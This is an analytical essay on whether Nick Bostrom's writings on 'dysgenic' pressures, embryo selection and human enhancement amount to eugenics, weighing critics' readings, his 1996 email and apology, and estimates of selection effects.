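# Do Nick Bostrom's writings on dysgenics and embryo selection support the charge of eugenics?

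## What is the charge, and what does "eugenics" mean in it?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher best known for his work on existential risk, his term for any danger that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 and led it until it closed in 2024. He also wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI. He has long been a leading transhumanist, meaning he thinks people should be free to use technology to go well beyond present human limits. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, as Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy*.

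Critics say some of Bostrom's published work is eugenic. The earliest text they cite is a 2002 article on existential risks that lists "dysgenic pressures" among the dangers. "Dysgenic" describes a supposed trend in which traits judged desirable become rarer because the people who carry them have fewer children. Critics also cite a 2014 paper with Carl Shulman on choosing among IVF embryos for intelligence. The other works they cite are about human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond what treating disease requires. These include "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), "The Reversal Test" (2006) and "Cognitive Enhancement" (2009). An email Bostrom sent in 1996 and the apology he posted for it in January 2023 are not scholarship, but they affect how people read these works.

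### What the word covers

Francis Galton coined "eugenics" in 1883 from Greek roots for good birth. He defined it as "the science of improving stock", which included giving "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing (quoted in Cavaliere 2018, *Looking into the shadow*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), which Bostrom cites, describes two approaches that eugenicists took in the early twentieth century. "Positive" eugenics encouraged people with prized traits to have children together. American county fairs, for example, gave prizes to the fittest families, as they did to livestock. "Negative" eugenics discouraged or prevented other people from having children. Its best-known method was forced sterilization, particularly of women, on grounds that included "feeble-mindedness", drinking and poverty.

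California sterilized some 20,000 people against their will and Nazi Germany more than 400,000, according to *A Short History of Eugenics* in Truthdig. Its author, the philosopher Émile P. Torres, is one of Bostrom's main critics. The Nazis went on from sterilization to mass murder. Sweden continued sterilizing people until 1975, and Japan sterilized over 16,500 under a law it passed in 1948 and repealed in 1996.

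Worry about birth rates helped drive the eugenics movement. American eugenicists warned that white Protestants had fewer children than Italian and Irish Catholic immigrants. In 1923 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a civilization that only artificial wombs had saved from "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population" (quoted in Harper 2021, *Elites Against Extinction*). So when Bostrom wrote about "dysgenic pressures" in 2002, he was using a term tied to this history, whatever he meant by it.

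Cavaliere, drawing on the work of historians, counts public-health programs and campaigns for contraception among eugenic activities, and socialists and feminists among eugenicists. She finds that they shared a concern with improving the quality of the population, by preserving features they thought good for the collective and reducing the transmission of bad ones. On that account, a person can be a eugenicist without favoring coercion. But according to *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (2021), a paper on genetic prediction in embryos, people now typically use the word as a pejorative for attempts to bring about a "better" population, especially by coercion or by limiting people's options. The same paper distinguishes two evils in the old policies, which were that officials imposed them on people against their will and that they implied the lives of less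 healthy people had less value. Someone who entirely rejects coercion might still be open to complaint about the second.

Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (2021) use the word much more broadly in *Can 'eugenics' be defended?*. They count as a eugenicist "everyone who considers pre-natal testing justifiable", along with anyone who thinks women should be free to weigh genetic information in choosing a sperm donor. Under that definition the charge against Bostrom is true, but it is also true of most people in countries with modern maternity care, which makes it nearly useless as a charge. That is roughly their point, since they think critics too often use the label as a substitute for a moral argument.

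The distinction between coercive and liberal eugenics matters most for Bostrom, and it falls between the wide sense of the word and the pejorative one. Coercive eugenics (the Stanford entry calls it "authoritarian") is state or social control over who has children, with the aim of changing a population's heredity. Liberal eugenics is the view that parents may freely choose genetic traits for their children without state direction. According to the Stanford entry, its defenders say that it aims at the good of the child or family rather than the state, that it leaves the decision to parents and allows for many ideas of a good life, and that the science is better now. They still accept limits, such as on choices that would give a child a life not worth living. They disagree about traits unrelated to disease, such as intelligence or height. Some think parents may select for them and others think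 parents morally ought to, though even those who speak of a duty generally do not call for legal compulsion.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who defended liberal eugenics in a 2004 book, thinks that making eugenics liberal turns "an evil doctrine" into "a morally acceptable one". According to *Liberal Eugenics*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues from consistency with things people already accept. If parents may shape a trait through upbringing, they may also shape it through genes, and if they may leave a genetic arrangement alone, they may also introduce it. He also holds that the state has no business deciding what people should be like, so it may neither breed them to a pattern nor stop parents from pursuing their own. Agar makes one exception. He would forbid parents to select lighter skin or heterosexuality to spare a child from prejudice, because such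 selection would leave the prejudice unchallenged. The reviewer points out that this exception breaks Agar's own rule, and that the same objection applies to enhancement generally, since it encourages people to look for biological fixes to social problems.

Sparrow (2010), in *Liberalism and Eugenics*, argues that the distinction fails whether or not the state intervenes. If the state leaves parents alone, they will choose by the standards of their society, and thousands of separate choices could produce a population that is "overwhelmingly white, blond-haired, blue-eyed, and heterosexual". If the state steps in to protect children from their parents' choices, officials decide which lives are worth having, which the liberal version promised to avoid. Sparrow's argument is about the results of free choice, so it does not show, and does not need to show, that a couple picking an embryo does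 the same wrong as a state board ordering a sterilization. The two still differ in who decides and against whose will. But the argument greatly weakens the assurance that the resulting population would be any more varied than the one the old eugenicists wanted.

### Three accusations under one word

Someone who calls Bostrom a eugenicist could mean that he favors controlling who reproduces (the coercion charge), that he favors genetic selection by parents (the selection charge), or that his work ranks people or groups by inherited intelligence (the ranking charge). Evidence for one charge may not support another.

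The coercion charge requires a passage in which Bostrom recommends control over reproduction, or a policy that amounts to it. Even some hostile readers do not claim to have found a call for state control. Jennifer Denbow, a political scientist, calls his thinking eugenic throughout *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes*, an article for the Center for Genetics and Society, but she grants that he disapproves of state mandates. She argues instead that he hopes social and economic pressure will lead more couples to select embryos, achieving eugenic ends without the state. He would be an advocate of social control only if he wanted couples to feel that pressure, not if he merely predicted that they would.

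Bostrom agrees that he favors wide parental choice, so the selection charge requires no investigation of his position. The remaining dispute is the moral one between people like Agar and people like Sparrow, which quotations cannot settle.

The charge that Bostrom ranks people is the hardest to pin down. Any paper about selecting embryos for intelligence has to assume that intelligence is partly heritable, roughly measurable and good to have. Critics can dispute each assumption, and Denbow calls Bostrom's claims about IQ deeply flawed. But she also writes that he ranks "the worth of individuals" by cognitive ability. Supporting that claim would require a text that treats cleverer people as mattering more, not just one that treats cleverness as useful. The charge that he ranks racial groups would require different evidence, and for that the critics turn to the email.

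### From the email to the papers

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, wrote to the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, in a thread about offensive ways of communicating. He gave as an example the sentence that Black people are "more stupid than whites", and said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He wrote that he thought Black people probably had a lower average IQ than mankind in general, denied disliking them or thinking it fair to treat them badly, and then used a racial slur to show how most people would hear him. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell noted in *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* (2023) that the email does not appear to mention eugenics.

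Torres found the email while working on a series about longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority. The thesis of the first article, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (Truthdig, 2023), is that longtermism is "eugenics on steroids". Torres means that racist, classist and ableist attitudes like those of the old eugenicists run through the movement, and that if powerful people carried out its program, the results would look much like what those eugenicists wanted. Torres argues for the first claim in this article and leaves the second for later.

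Torres reads everything Bostrom wrote afterward in light of the email. Six years later Bostrom warned of dysgenic pressures, and Torres sees a racial link in that warning because white people at the time tended to have fewer children than other groups. In a 2017 book chapter, Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg repeated that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. One of those papers reported lower vocabulary scores among Black people than white people, and attributed some earlier findings of no dysgenic trend to the omission of nonwhites. Torres also cites the 2014 paper, which discusses gaining up to 130 IQ points over ten rounds of embryo selection, as a sign of a fixation on IQ. Given all this and the apology, Torres finds it hard to avoid concluding that Bostrom still believes what he wrote in 1996.

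Torres's evidence varies in strength. The racial reading of the 2002 passage depends on a fact about birth rates that Torres supplies; the sentences Torres quotes from Bostrom do not mention race. The 2017 citation is better evidence because it ties a claim of Bostrom's to a source that compares racial groups, though citing a paper for a correlation falls well short of endorsing a genetic explanation of the gap between them. Torres also overstates the email at one point, saying it expresses the view that Black people are less intelligent "for genetic reasons". The passages that Torres and Cherwell reprint make a claim about average IQ and give no cause. Much of the article concerns other people, including the podcaster Sam Harris and the blogger Scott Alexander, which may be fair criticism of a milieu but is weak evidence about what Bostrom's papers recommend.

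Nearly all of this belongs to the ranking charge. On selection, Torres says that philosophers classify transhumanism as a form of liberal eugenics, and that "liberal" is misleading for reasons to be explained later. A follow-up, *Longtermism and Eugenics: A Primer*, adds that the old and new kinds are "not so different in practice". Torres does not accuse Bostrom of advocating coercion. The first article quotes a transhumanist FAQ, written mostly by Bostrom, that condemns the coercion of past programs and rejects their "racialist and classist assumptions". Torres replies that the movement's conduct contradicts these statements.

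### The apology

Bostrom published *Apology for an Old Email* on his website on 9 January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives. He wrote that he completely repudiated the email, that it did not accurately represent his views "then or now", and that he had apologized for it within 24 hours. He then raised the question of whether he supported eugenics and answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He wrote that eugenic justifications had accompanied some of the last century's worst atrocities. But he added that academic bioethicists sometimes use the word far more broadly, to cover views such as that parents going through IVF should have access to genetic screening, and that he would favor some practices in this wider class and oppose others. He was generally "favorable to wide parental choice", including some uses that would count as enhancement rather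 than therapy, "to the extent that this distinction makes sense".

That denies the coercion charge and accepts liberal eugenics in all but name. It is a fair use of the terms, because the common meaning of "eugenics" centres on coercion and bioethicists also use the broad one.

His answer about groups was less direct. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area of expertise and did not particularly interest him, and that he would leave the question to people with more relevant knowledge.

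Critics could not accept this part. Torres complained that Bostrom had apologized without retracting the claim, and Denbow that he had failed to repudiate "the racist pseudoscience on IQ". One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site whose users largely share Bostrom's concerns, wrote under *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* that the answer sounded like a dog-whistle. The answer does little to show that he privately holds the 1996 view, since a person with no opinion could also have written it. A better objection is that Bostrom had once asserted a racial difference in average intelligence as probably true, so he owed readers a plain statement of whether he still thought so. His statement that "it does not accurately represent my views" leaves unclear which parts he had dropped. Critics like Torres, who holds that there is no evidence of genetic differences between groups, think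 that calling the matter open already takes a side.

That January, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy responded to both the email and the apology, saying it rejected "the views themselves" as well as the language, Cherwell reported. When its investigation ended on 10 August 2023, the university said it did not consider Bostrom a racist or think he held racist views, and that it believed his apology was sincere. That wording comes from Bostrom's own page, where he quotes the finding beneath the apology with an ellipsis in the middle. The sentences he quotes are about his character and his remorse, and don't mention eugenics or his published work.

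## What does the 2002 passage on "dysgenic" pressures say?

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts the ways humanity could permanently lose its future into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. "Crunches" are outcomes in which people survive but never reach what he calls a posthuman level, a society of beings whom technology has made far more capable and longer-lived than anyone today. "Shrieks" and "whimpers" are posthuman futures that turn out badly. Section 5.3 covers one of the crunches, "dysgenic" pressures (the quotation marks are his), in fewer than 200 words. The first of its four paragraphs sets out a worry, and the other three give reasons not to worry much.

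Bostrom's worry starts from the conjecture that an advanced society may depend on having a large enough fraction of intellectually talented people. He gives no argument for this. It isn't obvious why the fraction should matter more than the number, since a large population with a small fraction of talented people could still have more of them than any past society.

He then writes that there currently seems to be a negative correlation "in some places" between intellectual achievement and fertility. He says that if such selection went on for long enough, humans might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species, which he jokingly names *homo philoprogenitus*, "lover of many offspring". He gives no source for the correlation and moves quickly from achievement to evolution, though people who study for many years might have fewer children simply because studying takes up those years. *Natural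 selection and quantitative genetics of life-history traits in Western women* (Kirk et al., 2001) sets out the conditions that must hold for natural selection to change a trait: variation in the trait has to go along with reproductive success, some of that variation has to be heritable, and no genetic constraint can stand in the way. Bostrom asserts something like the first condition and assumes the others. He cites the study in an appendix to the same article but doesn't use it here.

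In the second paragraph, Bostrom gives evidence against the worry. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a dysgenic trend. He adds that it was not yet settled whether this rise, called the Flynn effect, meant real gains in important mental functions.

Bostrom then turns to genetic engineering, which he thought would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health, long life and "other desirable traits". This sentence fits liberal eugenics best, because the parents choose and he mentions no role for the state. But defenders of liberal eugenics usually say that it serves the child or the family, whereas here parental choice appears as an answer to a problem with the population. Bostrom doesn't say that parents should choose for that reason, though a critic could fairly point out that the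 passage mixes the two aims.

In the last paragraph, Bostrom writes that "in any case" natural genetic evolution seems much too slow to have a significant effect before other developments make the issue moot. He cites a book on nanomedicine and the Transhumanist FAQ, most of which he wrote, to support this.

### Where the passage sits in the paper

Bostrom lists "dysgenic" pressures third of the four crunches he names, after resource depletion and a static world order that stops progress, and before "technological arrest", where the posthuman transition proves too difficult. He says the order within his lists roughly reflects probability, though he offers the ranking of bangs mainly as a basis for discussion.

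Taken literally, the ranking is odd because Bostrom put natural selection above the stalling of technology, even though selection would get the centuries it needs mainly if technology had already stalled. He partly acknowledged this dependence when he said that a substantial slowdown in technological and economic development would call for a closer look at the crunches. Otherwise, he thought any crunch much less probable than a bang, and he advised against letting crunches dominate anyone's thinking. His policy recommendations at the end of the paper include nothing about birth rates, but they list "intelligence augmentation" among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously because he thought it could help with many different risks.

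Bostrom returns to evolution in section 7.1, where he does call it a "weighty concern" for long-term strategy. He imagines machine intelligences and "uploads", human minds copied into computers, that can reproduce almost instantly. Those that spend everything on productive work would crowd out those that keep some time for play or other things people value, until the valuable activities disappear, and perhaps consciousness too. This scenario has little to do with who has children today, and it doesn't require anyone to become less intelligent.

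*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), the companion paper to section 7.1, offers more evidence to a critic looking for social control over reproduction. Bostrom argues there that under certain conditions the only remedy would be "a globally coordinated policy to control human evolution". Governments would use taxes, subsidies and laws to change which kinds of being reproduce most, and might ban the creation of the most dangerous kinds. This would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government. He explicitly includes both sexual reproduction and the copying of uploads in "reproductive success".

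That is, fairly literally, control over a population's heredity, and it shows that Bostrom has no absolute objection to it. But the policy differs greatly from the old eugenics programs, because it would protect beings that are conscious and enjoy their lives, however clever they are. He also considers preventing unwanted types from arising, and notes that advanced gene technology could scan all embryos for unwanted mutations. He calls that strategy a "non-starter" as a solution, partly because some people alive now would already embrace the ruthless way of life and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He treats the choice of policies for now as a separate question.

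### What Torres quotes, and whether it is about race

In the Truthdig article on longtermism, Torres quotes two sentences of section 5.3, about the negative correlation and the less brainy species, but omits the three paragraphs that follow. A reader would learn that Bostrom listed dysgenic pressures as an existential risk, but not that he thought other developments would make them irrelevant first. Torres comes closest to mentioning this when comparing Bostrom's 2002 claim to the blogger Scott Alexander's view that dysgenics is real but slow. Torres should have included the omitted part, because the article uses the passage as evidence of what Bostrom feared.

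Bostrom dismisses the trend mainly as too slow, which leaves some complaints unanswered. He doesn't question whether it makes sense to worry about the wrong people having children, and he doesn't mention what earlier governments did because of the same worry. He puts "dysgenic" in quotation marks, which suggests some distance from the word but barely acknowledges that history.

Torres's racial reading links the phrase "in some places" to the lower birth rates of white people. Bostrom doesn't say which places he means, but this reading confuses two kinds of comparison. Bostrom writes that in some places people with more intellectual achievement have fewer children. Torres compares birth rates between racial groups, which is relevant to Bostrom's claim only if one assumes that the groups with more children achieve less. The 1996 email shows that Bostrom once believed something close to that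 about Black people, so the suspicion has a basis. But the passage makes sense without that assumption, and "in some places" fits it badly, because someone thinking of a worldwide racial pattern would have little reason to limit the correlation to certain places.

His later writing points to education instead. In a note to the 2004 paper, Bostrom cites Kirk's study as finding that university-educated women have 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. He adds that Roman Catholic women have about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions, and that women among the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, have nine children on average. The note contains no racial comparison. In an essay on humanity's future, Bostrom (2009) predicts that if present conditions lasted long enough, people would evolve an aversion to contraceptives,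 a strong desire for big families and perhaps a disinclination to extended education. This doesn't prove what he meant in 2002, but "some places" most likely refers to countries where women can get both a long education and contraception.

### Footnote 47

Torres's other evidence is the later remark that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". Torres dates it to 2017, the year of a reprint, but it comes from footnote 47 of *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection on human enhancement. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) is a revised version of that chapter, and its matching passage omits the footnote. The evidence for a continuing preoccupation in 2017 is therefore weaker than Torres's dating suggests.

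The footnote also serves a different purpose from the 2002 passage. The chapter is about why, if a proposed enhancement to human beings would be an improvement, evolution hasn't already made it. One answer Bostrom and Sandberg offer is "value discordance", meaning that evolution favors whatever leaves more descendants, while people care about other things as well. Their example is contraception, which people value but evolution would not favor.

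Footnote 47 is attached to a sentence saying that general cognitive ability may have been an advantage in the evolutionary past. The footnote adds that the negative correlation might be a case of value discordance. If cleverer people now have fewer children, then evolution is not currently selecting for cleverness, and the fact that it has not made people cleverer is no sign that being cleverer would be bad for them. This is an argument for enhancement, with no prediction of a decline and no proposal to change birth rates.

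The note cites three studies. Udry (1978) is about the role of birth planning in fertility differences by intelligence. Vining and colleagues (1988) is about Japan and Sweden, so it would be an odd source for a covert point about Black and white Americans. *Intelligence and Fertility in the United States* (Van Court and Bean, 1985), the study Torres quotes, used a ten-word vocabulary test that the General Social Survey, a large American poll, gave to 6,021 people between 1974 and 1982. In all 15 groups of respondents, divided by year of birth, scores correlated negatively with number of children. The correlations ranged from −0.05 to −0.24, and 12 were statistically significant.

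Torres quotes the paper accurately on race and on the omission of nonwhites from earlier studies. But Van Court and Bean also analyzed white respondents alone. Fourteen of the 15 correlations were still negative and the other was zero, and they called the overall effect of excluding nonwhites "negligible". The exclusion mattered mainly for people born from 1925 to 1934, who had their children during the baby boom. In the older half of that group the correlation went from −0.10 to zero, and in the younger half from −0.08 to −0.03. Earlier studies had mostly sampled these birth years, so race helps explain why they found no dysgenic trend, but it does not explain the correlation that Bostrom and Sandberg cite the paper for.

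### How fast could such a trend work?

Predictions of declining intelligence had a poor record long before 2002, as Van Court and Bean recount. Early twentieth-century researchers found that schoolchildren with lower scores had more siblings, and predicted a loss of 1 to 1.5 IQ points per decade. Scotland tested all its 11-year-olds in 1932 and again in 1947, and the average score rose by 2.3 points. In England, 10-year-olds in 1950 scored 1.2 points higher than those of 1936.

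A study of Minnesota families in 1962 seemed to resolve the puzzle. Counting siblings leaves out adults who never have children, and in that sample 30% of people with IQs below 70 had never married, compared with 3 or 4% of those above 110. When those people were included, the correlation between IQ and number of children was slightly positive. In 1971 a reviewer reported that most investigators now thought human intelligence was evolving upward. Vining, whose later study Bostrom and Sandberg cite, reopened the question in 1982. He suggested that earlier researchers had found no negative correlation because they had mostly sampled people who had their children during the baby boom. Van Court and Bean tested this idea on a wider range of birth years and found partial support. In their data, people without children scored slightly higher than parents. Meisenberg (2010), reviewing American studies,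 reports a later analysis of the survey Van Court and Bean used, which found a negative relationship for everyone born after 1900. The correlation Bostrom mentioned without a citation was therefore defensible, at least for the United States.

The Flynn effect doesn't refute the worry on its own either. An essay on the transhumanist website HedWeb gives the usual reply that the genetic component of intelligence could fall while better schooling and nutrition raise measured scores. The worry then depends on the size of the genetic effect, which a standard formula from animal and plant breeding can roughly estimate.

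The breeder's equation is R = h² × S. R is the response, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S is the selection differential, the gap between the trait's average in a whole generation and its average among the members who become parents, with each parent counted once per child. Bolund (2016) defines heritability, h², as the trait's additive genetic variance divided by its total variance. This is the share of the differences between people that comes from the separate effects of the gene variants they carry.

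In Van Court and Bean's data, for example, Americans born from 1915 to 1919 had 2.6 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The correlation between test score and number of children was −0.14 after correction for the unreliability of the test. Multiplying that correlation by the standard deviation of IQ (15) and by 1.9 ÷ 2.6 gives an S of about −1.5 points. With an assumed heritability of 0.5, R is about −0.8 IQ points per generation, a loss of roughly a quarter of a point per decade if generations last 30 years. The same calculation for the other groups old enough to have finished having children gives losses of 0.4 to 1.6 points per generation.

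These numbers are only illustrative, because they are based on using a ten-word vocabulary test as a measure of IQ and on assuming that the link between scores and family size is as genetic as the scores themselves. If clever people have fewer children mainly because they stay in school longer, the true decline is smaller. But people with less education tend to have children younger, which would speed up the decline. The Flynn effect is usually estimated as a gain of around three points per decade, about ten times the illustrative loss. At 0.8 points per generation, a fall of 15 points would take nearly 600 years.

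Genetic studies since 2002 support both the direction of the trend and its slowness. Kong and colleagues (2017) studied about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, using a polygenic score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants linked to education. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, and they thought the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast. For Americans of European ancestry born from 1931 to 1953, Beauchamp (2016) estimated that selection was reducing schooling by about six weeks per generation, far less than schooling actually rose over the same period. In Britain, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) found that people with variants linked to more education and higher earnings had fewer children, mostly among poorer people and younger parents. The pattern reversed among older parents. The trend therefore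 looks like a product of present economic conditions, which may not last for the centuries that a large genetic change would need. Variants linked to education are also not the same as variants for intelligence, since staying in school depends on much else.

Measured intelligence scores have begun to fall in some countries. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) tested whether dysgenic reproduction explained the decline in Norway by comparing brothers among men called up for military service, whose scores rose and then declined for those born after the mid-1970s. If the decline came from less intelligent parents having more children, it should appear between families but not between sons of the same parents. They found that the differences between brothers reproduced both the rise and the fall, so the causes had to be environmental. Truthdig includes a 2019 tweet about the Norwegian decline by the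 AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a list of examples meant to show that eugenic attitudes persist among longtermists. In the tweet, Yudkowsky noted that dysgenic reproduction can't be the cause because the effect appears within families.

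## What do the embryo-selection and enhancement papers recommend?

In 2002 Bostrom wrote one sentence about the prospect of parents choosing their children's genes. He returned to the subject in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom 2014), written with Carl Shulman, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They asked whether parents could select IVF embryos for intelligence, how soon, and how society would change if many did. They concluded that selection alone may have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts" over 50 years, and that making eggs and sperm from stem cells could allow very large changes.

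The start is slow mostly because each step takes years. In *Superintelligence*, which covers the same subject, Bostrom allowed five to ten years to find enough of the relevant genes, ten for the practice to spread and 20 to 25 for the children to grow up.

### How much can choosing an embryo gain?

Embryo selection starts with ordinary IVF. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score for a trait, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Selection doesn't alter any genes, so the parents can only choose among the genetic combinations already present in their embryos.

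The possible gain depends on how much the embryos differ. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that genetic potential for IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half the standard deviation of 15 for IQ in the whole population. This figure follows if additive genetic differences account for half the variance in IQ, because about half of the additive variance occurs among children of the same parents (15 × √(0.5 ÷ 2) = 7.5).

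The best of two random draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. The best of two embryos therefore gains about 0.56 × 7.5 = 4.2 points over a random one, and the best of ten about 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5. Shulman and Bostrom's table gives the same 11.5 for the best of ten. They based the table on a simulation of ten million couples, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). Returns diminish quickly, and the best of 100 gains only 18.8 points.

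All of this assumes a perfect predictor. For a real one, the 0.5 in the formula must be lowered to the share of the variance in IQ that the score captures. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen used 33% as the share that common genetic variants could explain, and calculated an upper bound of about nine IQ points for selecting the best of ten embryos.

Even that is probably too generous, because a score can predict differences between strangers partly by picking up differences in their upbringing. That is no help in choosing between embryos who would grow up in the same home. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, uses a ceiling of 14% within families, and reports that existing IQ scores explain 4.9%. Putting each share into the formula gives these approximate gains in IQ points:

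| Share of variance captured | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (perfect predictor, 2014 assumptions) | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| 33% (Branwen's bound) | 3.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 14% (Gusev's ceiling) | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 4.9% (existing scores) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The bottom row is close to an earlier independent estimate. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) expected the top-scoring embryo to be about 2.5 IQ points above the average. They also found that its adult IQ would still vary widely. With so small a gain, parents would quite often pick an embryo with a lower adult IQ than one they passed over would have had.

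Shulman knew the practical gain was small when he was working on the article. In a 2013 forum thread, *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, a commenter who mentions a forthcoming paper with Bostrom, evidently Shulman, estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain under three points, based on the genetic results then available. He expected larger studies to multiply that gain several times within the decade, but by Gusev's figures they have not come close to doing so.

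### The 130 points

Torres's figure of "up to 130 points" comes from a different technique, iterated embryo selection. Scientists would make embryos, pick the ones with the best scores, turn their stem cells into new eggs and sperm, cross these to make more embryos, and repeat. Each round would take months instead of decades, so ten generations could pass in a few years without any child being born along the way. *Iterated embryo selection*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Shulman with first describing the technology in its current form in 2009. Sparrow (2013) described the same procedure and called it "in vitro eugenics".

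In the version of the table in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the IQ gain from ten generations of selecting the best one in ten embryos is given as "< 130", with a note that returns diminish. So 130 is a ceiling, and it assumes complete knowledge of the relevant common variants. Reaching it would take an average of 13 points a round, but each round of selection uses up some of the variation that later rounds depend on. Torres's "up to" is therefore literally correct, but the Truthdig article leaves out the reasons to expect less.

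Shulman and Bostrom also wrote that the procedure would need either many donors or considerable selection against harmful recessive genes to avoid inbreeding. The children would be less related to their parents than usual and more related to one another, which could put parents off. In the 2013 thread, Shulman argued against placing much confidence in speculation about gains of hundreds of points. He thought that genetic effects that add up neatly within the normal range may not do so well outside it, and that the spectacular results of animal breeding often come from traits, such as huge milk yields, that would be useless in the wild.

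Denbow calls the claim that the technique could add over 100 IQ points "unfounded and ludicrous". The claim follows from its assumptions, but it is hard to say what such a gain would mean. IQ scores rank people against a population, and a score 100 points above average should occur less than once in ten billion people, so no test could measure it.

An article in The New Atlantis, a journal generally critical of human enhancement, raises a better technical objection. Farmers can breed from the biggest cow without knowing any genetics, but an embryo has no intelligence to measure, so scientists would have to rely on correlations between genes and intelligence in people alive today. Those correlations may not hold for the much cleverer people they were trying to create. Growing cells in the laboratory for generation after generation could also favor genes that make cells easy to grow there,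 some of which might raise the risk of cancer. The article overstates the plan, describing "dozens or hundreds of generations" where Bostrom wrote "ten or more", but the objection also applies to ten.

Iterated selection also fits liberal eugenics less well than ordinary embryo selection does. A couple choosing among their own embryos can decide what they care about, but in iterated selection someone else would have to decide what to select for in each round, before most of the parents were involved. If the fixed costs were spread over many children, as Shulman and Bostrom suggested, parents would mainly choose whether to buy the result.

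### Forecast or advocacy?

Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 article is mostly a forecast. In the abstract, they describe an analysis of feasibility, timescale and possible effects, and recommend nothing. In their policy points, they add that regulators and funders could speed up or slow down the technology, and that its adoption may affect national competitiveness.

In an article for the Center for Genetics and Society, Denbow claims that Bostrom hopes parents will feel pressure to use embryo selection. Her evidence is his remark in *Superintelligence* that selection might become "the thing responsible enlightened couples do". The remark is a prediction about how norms might shift once elites take up the practice. Later in the same paragraph, Bostrom predicts that some governments might pay citizens to select for docility and obedience in everyone outside the ruling clan, and he can hardly be hoping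 for that. The passage doesn't support the claim that he wants parents to feel pressure.

He isn't neutral, though. He discusses moral objections mainly as a source of delay. He grants that an old-style breeding program would face major moral and political hurdles, but he sets it aside on the grounds that biotechnology would overtake it. He does at least mention the history here, which he had not done in 2002, and calls Germany's aversion to anything resembling enhancement understandable, given the atrocities committed there.

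The population-level framing does go beyond parental choice. The 2014 abstract begins with human capital as a determinant of "individual and aggregate economic outcomes" and an input to science, and few couples choose an embryo to benefit the economy or science. According to Cavaliere, concern for the quality of the population is what different kinds of eugenicists had in common. But someone can study an effect without aiming at it, just as an economist can calculate what smoking saves the pension system without wanting anyone to smoke.

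Denbow offers some evidence of Shulman and Bostrom's aims from outside the text. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded both Bostrom's institute and research in reproductive biotechnology, and a linked foundation gave $6.5 million to a team that had made mouse eggs or sperm from stem cells. These ties suggest that people around Shulman and Bostrom wanted the technology to advance. They are weaker evidence of why, since same-sex and infertile couples could use it to have genetically related children. Denbow also doesn't show that either author asked for the grants.

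### What Bostrom does recommend

Bostrom's recommendations are in the enhancement papers. In "Human Genetic Enhancements" (2003), he argues that parents should normally decide which enhancements to use for their children. He distinguishes traits that help only by putting someone ahead of others, such as height, from traits that are good even if everyone has them, such as health and intelligence. He sees no reason for society to promote the first kind. But he thinks there is a case for public support where an enhancement also benefits other people, and he suggests subsidies for poor families if enhancement would otherwise widen inequality.

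This is the closest he comes to recommending a population policy on genes, and it supports the critics' case better than the 2014 forecast does. A government that paid for embryo selection because clever citizens benefit everyone would be trying to improve its population, but it would not be controlling who has children, since any parent could take the money or refuse it.

The Transhumanist FAQ goes a little further, including the view that parents may have a moral responsibility to use safe and effective methods of having healthier children, but it leaves that judgment to individual conscience. It says the law should intervene only in extreme cases, such as a modification that would clearly harm the child. In a single sentence, the FAQ rejects both the old programs' coercion and prejudice and the idea that selective breeding could achieve much in a useful amount of time. Torres quotes part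 of that sentence. Denbow quotes only the point about selective breeding, which makes it look as if Bostrom's only objection to breeding people is that it takes too long.

"The Reversal Test" (2006), which Bostrom wrote with the philosopher Toby Ord, is about how people judge enhancement. If someone thinks that raising a trait would have bad consequences, Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be bad too. If so, they say, that person should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Without an explanation, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.
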